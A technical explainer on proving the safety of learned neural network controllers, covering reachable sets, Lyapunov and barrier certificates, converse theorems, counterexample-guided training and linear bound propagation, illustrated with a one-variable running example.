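# Verifying that a learned controller is safe: Lyapunov functions, reachable sets, Bayesian neural networks and the limits of testing

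## What has to be shown before a learned controller counts as safe

A learned controller is a neural network that steers a physical or simulated system, for example by setting the acceleration of a car, the climb rate of an aircraft or the torque on a robot's joint. Engineers derive a classical controller from equations, but a learned one is trained on recorded examples or by trial and error. The result is a function with hundreds to millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell whether it is safe by reading them. Verifying the controller means proving that the system it steers never does what a written requirement forbids. The methods come partly from control theory, where researchers have studied the stability of steered systems for more than a century, and partly from formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving programs correct.

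### The closed loop and its trajectories

The *state* of a system, x(t), is the list of numbers that describes it at time step t: positions, speeds, angles. The *dynamics*, f, is the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. The *controller*, or policy, is a function π from the current state to an action. Each action changes the state, and the new state is the controller's next input. System and controller running together in this way form the *closed loop*, and one equation describes it:

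x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

Much work on verifying neural networks checks only that a network gives acceptable outputs for a range of inputs, taken one at a time. That is not enough for a controller, because each action affects the inputs that follow, and actions that each look reasonable can together lead to a collision fifty steps later.

A safety requirement is defined using two sets of states: the starting states, from which the system may begin, and the unsafe states, which it must never enter. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that the loop produces from one starting state. In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) call a trajectory safe if it never reaches an unsafe state, and a system safe if all its trajectories are safe. A requirement written as a condition on trajectories is called a *specification*.

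Real specifications are quite detailed. Every year several research groups run their verification tools on a shared set of problems, and the organisers' report, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), includes a cruise control problem. One car follows another at a distance of 79 to 100 metres. The follower drives at 30 to 30.2 metres per second and the car in front at 32 to 32.2. Then the car in front brakes. For the next five seconds the gap has to stay above 10 metres plus the distance the follower covers in 1.4 seconds, a total of 52 metres at a speed of 30 metres per second. The controller is a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons, and it issues a new acceleration command every tenth of a second.

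A much smaller system, invented for illustration, will serve as the running example. Its state is a single number x, say the deviation of a machine from its set point, and its dynamics are

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

where u is the action. The controller is about the simplest network possible, with one learned weight w and the output u = −wx. Training has produced w = 0.7. The system starts with |x| at most 0.6, and it is unsafe when |x| is 1.2 or more.

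With no control (u = 0), every step multiplies the deviation by 1.2. Starting from 0.6, the state goes to 0.72, 0.864, 1.037 and then 1.244, so the system is unsafe after four steps. With the controller on, the equation becomes x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 0.7x(t) = 0.5x(t), and each step halves the deviation, from 0.6 to 0.3, 0.15 and then 0.075. One line of algebra proves this for every starting state and for all time. With a real network inside f(x, π(x)), no such short proof is available, so verification methods are needed instead.

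### Why a good average is no evidence about the worst run

Reinforcement learning, the usual form of training by trial and error, adjusts a controller to raise its expected reward, an average over many runs. That average can be high even if the controller occasionally fails. Suppose training on the running example had produced a network that outputs −0.7x everywhere except for states between 0.59 and 0.60, where it outputs +0.5. From 0.595 the next state is 1.214, which is unsafe. Those states make up only 1/120 of the starting range, so the average reward would barely change, but the system would still be unsafe by the definition above.

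One branch of reinforcement learning tries to build safety into training by assigning a cost to undesirable events and requiring the total cost of an episode (one complete run of the task) to stay within a budget. But most of its methods apply the budget to the expected cost, so the same problem returns. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that has zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

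They also tested policies trained with five standard methods on three simulated navigation tasks, running 100 test episodes for each policy. The average cost in the worst tenth of episodes ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on mean cost, so checking the mean would have caught them. On one task, however, a method called constrained policy optimization passed that check with a mean cost of 19, even though its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

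Even the worst tenth of trajectories can be far less dangerous than the worst one. At DeepMind, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling (*Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, 2018). After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of a thousand episodes would have had a 99 percent chance of recording no falls.

### Three choices that fix what a claim means

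To prove or refute that a controller is safe, we must first specify whether safety is certain or only probable, how long it lasts, and which dynamics we assume.

*Sure safety* means that every possible trajectory is safe, while *probabilistic safety* means that a trajectory is safe with at least a stated probability. Lechner and colleagues point out that a 99.9 percent guarantee for an autonomous vehicle is too weak if millions of them are on the road. At one failure in a thousand, a million vehicles would have about a thousand failures. Sure safety is not always possible. If normally distributed noise is added to each step of the running example, no value of w makes it surely safe, because the noise is unbounded and some trajectory will always cross 1.2. Proofs of sure safety therefore need bounded disturbances. For example, one of the competition's problems, a simplified car that must reach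 a goal region, has an error term of at most one ten-thousandth in its acceleration.

The *horizon* is the number of time steps that a claim covers. It can be finite, as with the five seconds of the cruise control problem, or infinite. A finite horizon may be enough for a manoeuvre that ends, such as a landing, but it can mislead for a machine that runs all day. If the controller in the running example is switched off and the system starts at x = 0.01, the deviation stays below 1.2 for 26 steps and passes it on the 27th. A claim of safety over 20 steps from that state would be true but of little use. Because a simulation always stops after a finite number of steps, it cannot in general establish an infinite-horizon claim about a system.

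Sometimes the dynamics f come from physics, with known masses and lengths. In other cases engineers fit f to recorded data, often as a second neural network. A verifier can handle both. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial by Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), treats the dynamics and the controller as one long calculation and allows networks in either. But when f is fitted, the proof holds for the fitted function and does not establish how closely that function resembles the machine. Small modelling decisions can also change the outcome. In the 2026 competition, three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its safe range within half a second and keeps it there for another half second. A fourth tool, immrax, found a violation for the same network. Its developers had modelled the controller as acting continuously, whereas the others updated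 the action every twentieth of a second.

### Soundness and the three verdicts

A verification method is *sound* if it never classifies an unsafe system as safe. Sound methods are often inconclusive, but a result of "safe" from one of them is a theorem about the model. Testing is not sound, because the tests may miss a dangerous starting state.

Soundness would be easy if one could compute exactly which states a system visits, but Li and colleagues note that this is generally intractable for nonlinear dynamics with a neural network in the loop. Most methods therefore compute an *over-approximation*, a set or pair of bounds guaranteed to contain every true value and possibly others. If this larger set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe.

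The "possibly more" is a problem because the excess can grow quickly, as the running example shows. The true states after one step lie between −0.3 and 0.3. A crude method bounds the two terms of the equation separately. With x between −0.6 and 0.6, the term 1.2x lies between −0.72 and 0.72, and −0.7x lies between −0.42 and 0.42. Adding the bounds gives −1.14 to 1.14. This interval contains all the true states, but it is nearly four times too wide because the method ignores that both terms depend on the same x and partly cancel. A second step widens the interval to ±2.17, well past the unsafe threshold of 1.2. The system is safe, since no actual trajectory comes near 1.2, but the method cannot prove it.

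So a verifier needs three verdicts. *Proved* means that the bounds rule out every violation. *Refuted* means that the verifier has found a counterexample, a specific state at which the condition fails. *Undecided* covers the rest. The program in the tutorial, α,β-CROWN, reports these as "verified", "falsified" and "unknown". It usually searches for a counterexample first, then computes bounds. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the region into smaller pieces, which tightens them. If it runs out of time before reaching a proof or a counterexample, it reports "unknown".

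The meaning of a refutation also depends on which condition was tested. A counterexample to the safety requirement itself is a real failure of the modelled system, but a counterexample to an inequality in a proposed proof rules out only that proof, and another may succeed.

All three verdicts are common in practice. CORA, one of the four tools in the 2026 competition, reached a proof on 14 of its 23 problem instances (in one case only after its developers had shrunk the set of starting states), refuted seven and left two undecided. One of the undecided instances was a spacecraft docking problem. The simulated runs looked stable, but Sasaki and colleagues report that the over-approximation "explodes over time". The other was a double pendulum, for which a rival tool, CROWN-Reach, found a proof in 67 seconds by dividing the starting states into 225 pieces. An undecided verdict therefore mostly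 reflects the method and the computing time spent, and is not even mild evidence of danger or safety.

These were small networks, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The double pendulum has only four state variables.

### The order of work

Verification starts with a requirement that specifies the system's possible starting states, the unsafe states it must avoid, the time horizon, and whether safety must be certain or only probable. Much can go wrong at this step, because a proof can be valid even if the requirement is wrong.

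The next decision is what kind of argument to attempt. A *certificate* is a function of the state whose inequalities, once proved over a region, cover all future time steps at once, so it is the natural choice for an infinite horizon. The best-known kind is the Lyapunov function, which shows that a system settles at a target. A *reachable-set computation* follows all the states the system can occupy, step by step. It suits requirements with deadlines and obstacles, and the engineer doesn't have to find a certificate. Testing requires only the ability to run the system, so it remains possible when the network is too large or the model too poor for either proof. But Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) stress in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that failing to find failures does not guarantee that there are none.

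The next step is to carry out the proof, and then to ask whether the weights are really fixed. In a Bayesian neural network, each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value, so a proof made for one value may not hold for others. In the running example, the deviation halves at every step when w = 0.7, but when w = 0.1 it grows by a tenth at every step, without limit. Testing then has to address whatever the proof leaves open.

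The last step is to compare the model with the machine. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe a robotic arm for catching space debris, with 20 written requirements that included avoiding collisions and touching the object in the right place. They examined the system in simulation and on a physical testbed, and some requirements that had appeared satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the hardware.

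## Which safety requirements a Lyapunov function can express

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced Lyapunov functions in his 1892 doctoral dissertation. A Lyapunov function is a quantity, rather like energy, that falls along every trajectory and is lowest only at the target state. A system that has one must end up at the target, and a verifier can establish this without solving the system's equations. The conditions concern a single time step, which is a great practical advantage for learned controllers because the verifier doesn't have to follow the network through many steps in a row. But the conditions prove only that the system settles, which doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

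### The conditions and their proof

An *equilibrium* is a state that the system, once there, never leaves. Suppose it lies at x = 0, and write g(x) = f(x, π(x)) for the state that follows x in the closed loop. A function V is a Lyapunov function on a region around the equilibrium if two conditions hold there:

V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x

V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x other than 0

A continuous-time system specifies the state's rate of change, ẋ = g(x), rather than its next value, so the decrease condition becomes ∇V(x)·g(x) < 0. The gradient ∇V(x) lists the slopes of V along each coordinate, and its dot product with the velocity g(x) is the rate at which V changes as the state moves.

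*Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) gives the proof that these conditions imply convergence. It uses a *sublevel set*, the set of states where V(x) is at most a number c. The proof assumes that this set is closed and bounded, that V and g are continuous, and that the decrease condition holds throughout the set. A trajectory that starts in the set cannot leave it, because V would have to rise above c. The values V(x(0)), V(x(1)), V(x(2)), ... keep falling but cannot drop below zero, so they approach some limit L.

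Suppose L were greater than zero. The trajectory would then stay forever among states where V lies between L and c. V falls at each of these states because none of them is the target, and since they form a closed and bounded set, there is a smallest decrease, γ > 0. After more than c/γ steps V would be negative, which is impossible. So L is zero, and since V is zero only at the target, the state converges to it.

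The state stays inside the sublevel set as long as V never increases, and this is often enough for safety. Convergence requires the stronger condition that V strictly decreases. Bof and colleagues treat the two results separately.

In the running example, where g(x) = 0.5x, the function V = x² works. The next value is (0.5x)² = 0.25x², so V falls to a quarter at every step, going from 0.36 at the edge of the starting range to 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0056. The controller from the previous section that was faulty only between 0.59 and 0.60 fails this test, because at x = 0.595 V jumps from 0.354 to 1.474.

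### The region of attraction

The *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the target. In the running example it is the whole line, because the controller halves the state at every step. Real actuators have limits, so suppose the machine cannot deliver an action larger than 0.2 in either direction. When x exceeds 0.286, the action is then limited to −0.2, and the state follows x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 0.2. From 0.6 the system still converges, but more slowly, passing through 0.52, 0.424 and 0.309. From exactly 1 it stays at 1, and from 1.05 it drifts away and is unsafe after eight steps. The limit therefore shrinks the region of attraction to the interval between −1 and 1.

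V = x² still decreases everywhere inside that interval except at 0, so every trajectory that starts in a sublevel set x² ≤ c with c below 1 converges to 0. This simple function therefore covers practically the whole region of attraction, although a Lyapunov function usually covers only part of it.

Li and colleagues take the states in a box where V is below a chosen level ρ, and check that from each one V falls by at least a fixed fraction κ and the next state is still in the box. The second check is needed because V may also be low somewhere outside the box, so a trajectory could jump there while V falls, and nobody has checked what happens next. Any trajectory that starts among the checked states stays among them, so they form an *invariant set*, and all of them belong to the region of attraction. The fraction κ also bounds how quickly V falls: after t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times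 its starting value. In the running example without the actuator limit, κ is 0.75.

A sublevel set can also prove that the system avoids unsafe states. If the set contains all the starting states and none of the unsafe ones, no trajectory reaches an unsafe state, because none leaves the set. In the running example, V is at most 0.36 on the starting states and at least 1.44 on the unsafe ones, so any level that is at least 0.36 and below 1.44 separates them. With the limited actuator, the level must also be below 1, so 0.36 still works. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, note that every Lyapunov function yields a family of barrier functions in this way. A barrier function is a certificate that only has to prove that the system avoids unsafe states.

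### A stable system can pass through danger

Convergence concerns where a trajectory ends and leaves open how it gets there. Add to the running example an outside push d that fades by half at each step:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + d(t)

d(t+1) = 0.5d(t)

This system converges to zero from every starting state. But starting from x = 0.6 and d = 1, the deviation rises to 1.3, which is unsafe, before falling to 1.15, 0.825 and 0.5375.

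The function V = x² + 2d² is a Lyapunov function for the system. At each step it falls by 0.75x² − xd + 0.5d², which is positive unless x and d are both zero. At the starting state x = 0.6, d = 1, its value is 2.36, and the sublevel set at that level extends to x = 1.54, well into the unsafe range. No other Lyapunov function, even one with extra state variables, could show that this starting state is safe, because the trajectory from it enters the unsafe range. A function with a sublevel set that contained the starting state and excluded the unsafe range would have to increase along that trajectory, which the decrease condition forbids.

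If the push is at most 0.5, the same function proves safety, because V is then at most 0.86 at the start and the sublevel set reaches only to x = 0.93. V can fail to prove safety for intermediate pushes, even when the system is safe. With pushes of up to 0.8, the deviation never exceeds 1.1, so the system is safe, but the smallest sublevel set of V = x² + 2d² that contains all the starting states extends to x = 1.28. The engineer then has to look for another function.

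*Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2020) proves that a continuous-time system with bounded disturbances has a smooth Lyapunov function if it is stable at the target, converges to it from all starting states and avoids the unsafe states on the way. The function is defined on a region that contains the starting states and the target but no unsafe state, and it rises towards infinity at the region's edge. Conversely, any such system that has a function of this kind is stable, convergent and safe in the same sense. The target can be a bounded set instead of a single state.

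Meng and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal that required one function on the entire state space rather than only on a region. Other researchers later showed that the proposal's conditions can hold only if the unsafe set is infinitely large, so it cannot handle an ordinary obstacle such as a pillar in a room.

### Safe systems that never settle

Without friction, a mass on a spring oscillates forever once it is pulled aside and released. Let p be its position and v its velocity, in units that make the equations ṗ = v and v̇ = −p. If p² + v² is at most 0.36 at the start, |p| never exceeds 0.6, so the mass stays within a safety limit of |p| ≤ 1.2.

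However, no strictly decreasing function V exists for this system, because after one full swing it returns to its starting state, where V has the same value as before. The system does have an equilibrium at rest, so the obstacle is the strict decrease condition. Adding state variables would not remove this obstacle, but requiring only that the function never increase does. The energy E = p² + v² meets this weaker condition, since it changes at the rate 2pv − 2vp = 0. Each of its sublevel sets is therefore invariant, which is enough to meet the safety requirement.

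A non-increasing function can sometimes prove convergence as well. With a little friction, the second equation becomes v̇ = −p − bv, where b is a small positive number, and the energy changes at the rate −2bv². This rate is zero whenever v = 0, including at the far end of each swing, so E still fails the strict condition. Convergence instead follows from LaSalle's theorem, which Bof and colleagues include in its discrete-time form. Under this theorem, trajectories in a closed, bounded invariant set approach the largest invariant set among the states where the function does not change. The spring pulls the mass back at once at the end of a swing, so the system can remain at v = 0 only if p = 0 too.

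A system has no margin for error if its Lyapunov function stays constant instead of decreasing. For example, if the frictionless spring is simulated crudely in time steps of 0.1, with p + 0.1v as the next position and v − 0.1p as the next velocity, the energy grows by one percent per step. The size of the swing doubles within 140 steps.

Meng and colleagues found that invariance and convergence almost coincide when the invariance also holds under slightly larger disturbances. Suppose a closed and bounded set of states is invariant under every disturbance up to a certain size. Then, under any smaller limit on the disturbances, trajectories that start near the set converge to it, so a Lyapunov function exists with the whole set as its target. If a trajectory could start just outside the set and stray, a slightly stronger disturbance could carry a state from inside the set along the same path,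 and the set would not be invariant.

Their counterexample shows why the limit has to be smaller. The system is ẋ = −x + x² + d, where the disturbance d lies between −0.25 and 0.25, and states from 0.6 upwards are unsafe. With d at its maximum, the rate of change equals (x − 0.5)². A system that starts between −1 and −0.9 approaches 0.5 but never passes it, so it is safe. From any state just above 0.5, however, it diverges to infinity. A Lyapunov function exists for any disturbance limit below 0.25, but not for 0.25 itself. The strict decrease condition therefore excludes mainly those bounded systems that a slightly larger disturbance could make unsafe.

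By contrast, the task of avoiding an intruder aircraft has no equilibrium. Lechner and colleagues used a simplified version as one of their test problems and called its requirement "non-Lyapunovian". The state consists of the aircraft's own altitude and the intruder's altitude and horizontal distance, and different encounters end in different states.

Using the horizontal distance to the intruder as V would prove that the encounter ends, since the distance falls at every step until the two have passed each other, but not that it ends without a collision. Collisions happen at short distances, where V is low, so every sublevel set that contains the faraway starting states also contains the collisions. Adding state variables does not supply a common final state. The natural alternative is a barrier function, which does not require convergence.

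Engineers can give some systems without a resting state an equilibrium by adding variables to the state. A drone that follows a moving reference never comes to rest, but if the reference becomes part of the state, the tracking error can have an equilibrium at zero. Dawson and colleagues describe a more general tool, the *contraction metric*, which defines a distance between neighbouring trajectories that shrinks exponentially over time. A single proof with a contraction metric covers every reference path that the drone can physically follow.

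### Order, deadlines and repetition

Position and velocity alone cannot express the requirement "dock before the fuel runs out", because two spacecraft can have the same position and velocity while one has a full tank and the other is nearly empty. Adding the fuel level as a state variable solves this. The unsafe states are then those in which the tank is empty and the spacecraft has not docked.

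A Lyapunov function with a known decay rate can then prove that the system meets the deadline. In the running example, suppose that a deviation of at most 0.01 counts as docked, that each step burns one unit of fuel and that the tank holds ten. V has to fall from 0.36 to 0.0001. After six steps it is at most 0.36 × 0.25⁶, or about 0.00009, which leaves four units of fuel. The proof needs the tolerance because the state halves at every step and never reaches exactly zero.

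Meng and colleagues treat a general form of this requirement, which they call reach-avoid-stay. The system must enter a target set within a finite time, remain there, and avoid the unsafe states throughout. Reaching a target does not by itself imply stability, since a system may start close to the target and make a long detour before returning. Their theorem is therefore slightly weaker here. If the system meets the requirement under disturbances of a given size, a Lyapunov function exists for every smaller size.

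Requirements about the order of events also need memory. For example, a robot may have to pick up a part before it enters a press. Its position at the press does not show whether it has picked up the part, but a variable that switches from 0 to 1 at the pick-up does. The states in which the robot is at the press and the variable is 0 then form an ordinary unsafe set. The controller does not need this variable as an input, as long as the model in the proof includes it. Each added variable makes verification harder, because the verifier must cover a state space with one more dimension.

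Repetition is harder to express. A robot that must keep returning to its charger must also keep leaving it, so a function that is lowest at the charger has to rise on every departure, which violates the decrease condition. If the requirement limits the gap between visits to, say, 50 steps, it can be restated as avoidance by counting the steps since the last visit and requiring that the count never reach 51. A non-increasing function may be able to prove that. If the requirement is only that the robot always return eventually, no count is forbidden, and the proof needs a certificate that may rise at each visit but must fall between visits, such as those that later researchers developed for temporal logic.

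### Requirements that the model cannot state

Some requirements depend on a quantity that the model leaves out. For example, a motor must not overheat, but the model may not include its temperature. An engineer can add the temperature to the model, with a rule for how it changes, and then express the requirement as an unsafe set.

"The hospital robot must not startle patients" is different, because no agreed quantity measures being startled. The engineer can substitute a measurable requirement, such as that the robot must move at less than half a metre per second within two metres of a person. A Lyapunov or barrier function may well prove this, but the proof covers only speed and distance, and someone would still have to observe patients to find out whether they stay calm. No choice of V can prove the original requirement, because it has no formal statement.

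### A function exists, but perhaps not in the chosen form

A search for a Lyapunov function can fail because the system is unstable or because the search was too narrow. *Converse theorems* state that every stable system of a given class has a Lyapunov function, so if a system in that class is stable, a failed search was too narrow. The survey *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (2015) lists early papers by José Luis Massera and Jaroslav Kurzweil from 1949 to 1957.

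The usual proofs construct V from the system's future states. Bof and colleagues give such a proof for systems whose distance from the target shrinks exponentially, defining V(x) as the sum of the squared distances over the next N steps. For the running example, extending the sum to infinity gives x² + 0.25x² + 0.0625x² + …, which equals (4/3)x². One step later, only the first term has dropped out of the sum, so V has fallen by exactly x².

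The same idea settles the case left open above, with pushes of up to 0.8. Let V be the largest value of |x(t)|/0.95ᵗ over the present and all future steps t. V falls by at least five percent per step, is at most 1.16 on the starting states and is at least 1.2 on the unsafe ones, so a sublevel set separates them. But constructing V required a formula for every future state, and that formula would have been enough to check the system's safety directly. Nobody has such a formula for a neural network controller. Converse theorems therefore guarantee that a Lyapunov function exists but give little help in finding it.

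In practice engineers choose a form for V and search for its coefficients. Polynomials were long the favourite, because one can demand that V and its rate of decrease both be sums of squares of other polynomials, and standard optimisation software then finds the coefficients. But a stable system need not have a Lyapunov function of this form, even if its own equations are polynomials. Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstić and Pablo Parrilo gave a very simple example in *A globally asymptotically stable polynomial vector field with no polynomial Lyapunov function* (2011):

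ẋ = −x + xy

ẏ = −y

Every trajectory converges to the origin, as the function V = log(1 + x²) + y² proves. Write s for x²/(1 + x²), which lies between 0 and 1. The rate of change of V is then

−2s + 2sy − 2y² = −[(y − s)² + y² + s(2 − s)]

Every term in the square brackets is zero or positive, and all of them vanish together only at the origin.

Ahmadi's thesis, *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012), shows that no polynomial can be a Lyapunov function for this system by comparing any candidate's values at two points on a trajectory. The system's explicit solution shows that a trajectory starting at (k, k) reaches (eᵏ⁻¹, 1) after a time of log k. From (10, 10), for instance, x climbs to 8,103 before it starts to fall. A Lyapunov function has to be lower at the second point than at the first. But as k grows, a polynomial's value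 grows only like a power of k at the first point and exponentially at the second, so for large k it is higher at the second. (If the candidate does not depend on x along the line y = 1, the argument uses a nearby line instead.) For k = 10, the polynomial x² + y² rises from 200 to about 66 million between the two points, while the logarithmic function falls from 104.6 to 19. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) extends the negative result to ratios of polynomials.

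This problem is less serious for a safety requirement because it arises far from the origin. Inside the circle x² + y² < 1, the simple function x² + y² satisfies both Lyapunov conditions, so it is enough for a proof that only has to cover starting states in that circle.

Other systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function even close to the target. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (Ahmadi and El Khadir, 2018) gives an example of such a system with terms of degree seven. Polynomial Lyapunov functions still seemed possible for *homogeneous* systems, in which all terms have the same degree, so that the behaviour on a circle around the origin determines the behaviour everywhere. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (Ahmadi and Parrilo, 2013) had conjectured that every stable homogeneous system has one.

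*A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (Liu and Fitzsimmons, 2026) disproves the conjecture with a system in two variables and terms of degree three. A computer checked the main result in the proof language Lean. The system's state circles the origin, moving outwards in some directions and inwards in others, and ends each turn closer to the origin than it began. A Lyapunov function has to vary strongly with direction to compensate for the outward stretches. The paper gives the function (x² + y²)·exp(−10xy/(x² + y²)), which differs by a factor of about 22,000 between directions at the same distance. No polynomial of any degree can vary with direction in the way this system requires. The dynamics require the sizes of two coefficients to add up to at least 2.5, but neither could exceed 1 in a polynomial that satisfied the Lyapunov conditions. A ratio of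 polynomials does work for this system.

There is also no quick general test for stability that would make the search unnecessary. Ahmadi and Parrilo proved that deciding stability is strongly NP-hard already for systems of degree three, so no efficient algorithm handles all cases unless P = NP. The same holds for deciding whether a ball of states is invariant, a question even closer to safety. A failed search through one family of functions therefore leaves stability undecided, and a more flexible family, such as neural networks, may still contain a function that proves it.

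The table sorts the requirements by what a Lyapunov function can do for them.

| Requirement | Can a Lyapunov function prove it? | Obstacle | Do extra state variables help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle at a target | Yes | None | Not needed |
| Settle and avoid unsafe states on the way | Yes, if a sublevel set separates the starting states from the unsafe ones | Decrease condition, if a trajectory really enters danger | No |
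| Stay within limits while swinging forever | Only in the weaker, non-increasing form | Strict decrease | No |
| Avoid an intruder, with no common final state | Not directly; a barrier function can | Missing equilibrium | No |
| Follow a moving reference | Yes, for the tracking error | Missing equilibrium | Yes, the reference |
| Dock before the fuel runs out | Yes, with a known decay rate | Missing memory | Yes, the fuel level |
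| Do one thing before another | Yes, if the system also settles | Missing memory | Yes, a record of the first event |
| Return again and again | No | Decrease condition | Only if there is a longest permitted gap |
| Do not startle patients | No | Missing formal statement | Only for a measurable substitute |

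## Finding and proving a Lyapunov function for a neural network controller

A neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so it is a natural choice for V when polynomials fail. Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao set the pattern for most later work in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019). They trained one network as the controller and another as V, then used a solver to search for states that violated the Lyapunov conditions. They added these states to the training data and repeated the process until the solver proved that no violations remained. Researchers call this *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*. The training needs no guarantee, because a sound solver will not certify a V that violates the conditions.

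### A V that is positive by construction

A suitable formula makes V zero at the target and positive everywhere else whatever the weights are, and the solver then only has to prove the decrease. One of the simplest is

V(x) = ReLU(N(x) − N(0)) + ε‖x‖₁

Here N is an ordinary neural network, ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0, ε is a small positive number, and ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the state's coordinates. The first term is never negative and is zero at the target, and the second is positive everywhere except the target.

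In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) compared this formula with several others. The most successful neural one was the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network, or PLNet, in which V(x) is half the squared distance between the outputs G(x) and G(0) of a network G. G is built so that any two outputs are between μ and ν times as far apart as their inputs. V(x) therefore lies between μ²/2 and ν²/2 times the squared distance from x to the target, and the ratio of ν to μ limits how elongated the sublevel sets of V can be.

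The controller needs a similar precaution, because the target is an equilibrium only if the network outputs exactly the action that holds the system there. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, use the formula

π(x) = c·tanh(N(x) − N(x\*) + tanh⁻¹(u\*/c))

where x\* is the target, u\* is the action that holds the system there and c is the actuator's limit. At the target the two network terms cancel and the output is u\*. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the action never exceeds the limit.

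### Training against counterexamples

Training both networks together from random weights often fails. A random controller may make the system unstable, in which case no V exists for it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore first train the controller to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, a classical controller computed from a linear approximation of the dynamics. They then train V to fit this controller, and finally train both networks together.

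The training penalty at a state x is ReLU(V(g(x)) − V(x) + δ), where g(x) is again the next state. It is zero if V falls by at least the margin δ, and otherwise it equals the shortfall. Violations tend to be rare, so random states are a poor test of this condition, and an attack is used to search for violations. The usual attack, *projected gradient descent*, starts from many random states and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that makes the violation worse. If a state leaves the training region, the attack moves it back to the edge. Any state where V does not fall is added to the training data.

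A gradient attack can still miss faults. The faulty controller from the first section misbehaves only when x is between 0.59 and 0.60. Outside that interval, with V(x) = |x|, the slope leads the attack towards zero and away from the fault, so it can find the fault only by starting inside the interval. With one state variable, at least one of a thousand random starts will almost certainly land there, but with six variables, a fault that narrow in every direction fills about one part in three trillion of the region.

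Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, add a second attack that doesn't use gradients, because the slope of tanh is almost zero for large inputs. This attack moves a swarm of a thousand candidate states, each towards the worst violations that it and the others have found. In addition, 30 percent of the searches start close to the target, where proofs often fail.

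The choice of training region matters as much as the attack. In the two-stage work by Li and colleagues, the final region of attraction for a pole balanced on a cart fills less than one percent of the training box, so random sampling would yield almost only states that the controller cannot save. They rely on a theorem by Zubov about a function W that is 0 at the target and satisfies

∇W(x)·g(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x))

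where Ψ is positive away from the target and g(x) is the rate of change, since their systems run in continuous time. If W approaches 1 at the edge of a region, that region is the entire region of attraction, not just a part of it.

The first stage trains V to approximate such a W. Gradient steps then find states to train on, some where V is clearly below 1, which should be inside the region, and others where V is close to 1, which should be near or beyond the edge. This stage also simulates trajectories from the inside states and enlarges the box to contain every state that the converging trajectories visit. The second stage is the counterexample loop.

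Li and colleagues used the cart and pole and a quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane to test what each part contributes. With random sampling, or without the first stage, every run failed. With the first stage alone, the controllers passed the simulation test in every run, but a gradient attack always found states that violated the Lyapunov condition, so simulations alone would not have revealed that V was invalid.

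### Straight-line bounds

Once the attacks find nothing more, the proof must cover all the states between those visited in training. The program α,β-CROWN splits the controller, the dynamics and V into elementary operations and bounds each one between two linear functions.

For a ReLU whose input z lies between l and h, there are three cases. If l is at least 0, the output is z, and if h is at most 0, the output is 0. Both are exact. If l is negative and h positive, the bounds are

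αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper bound is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower bound is a line through the origin.

The controller of the running example, u = −0.7x, is the same function as a network with two ReLU neurons, u = −0.7·ReLU(x) + 0.7·ReLU(−x). The next state is then

1.2x − 0.7·ReLU(x) + 0.7·ReLU(−x)

For x between −0.6 and 0.6, ReLU(x) lies between αx and 0.5x + 0.3, and ReLU(−x) lies between −αx and −0.5x + 0.3. To get an upper bound on the next state, we replace ReLU(x) with its lower line, because its coefficient is negative, and ReLU(−x) with its upper line. With α = 1 this gives

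1.2x − 0.7x + 0.7(−0.5x + 0.3) = 0.15x + 0.21

which is at most 0.3, at x = 0.6. By symmetry the lower bound is −0.3. These are exactly the true limits, whereas the crude method in the first section gave ±1.14. Linear bounds keep the cancellation that the crude method lost, because x stays in the formula as a variable until the end. The choice of α also matters, since α = 0 would give an upper bound of 0.72. The program adjusts these slopes to make the bounds as tight as it can, and they are the α in its name.

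In a deeper network the calculation runs backwards from the output. At each layer the program replaces every ReLU with one of its two lines, depending on the sign of its coefficient, and then substitutes the weighted sums that feed the layer, until only the state x is left. The result is a single linear function that bounds the whole expression. Its largest and smallest values over a box are easy to compute because they occur at corners. The program must already have the input range of every neuron, which it finds by applying the same procedure to the part of the network that leads up to that neuron. Li and colleagues note in their tutorial that one run of this procedure takes about as long as computing a gradient.

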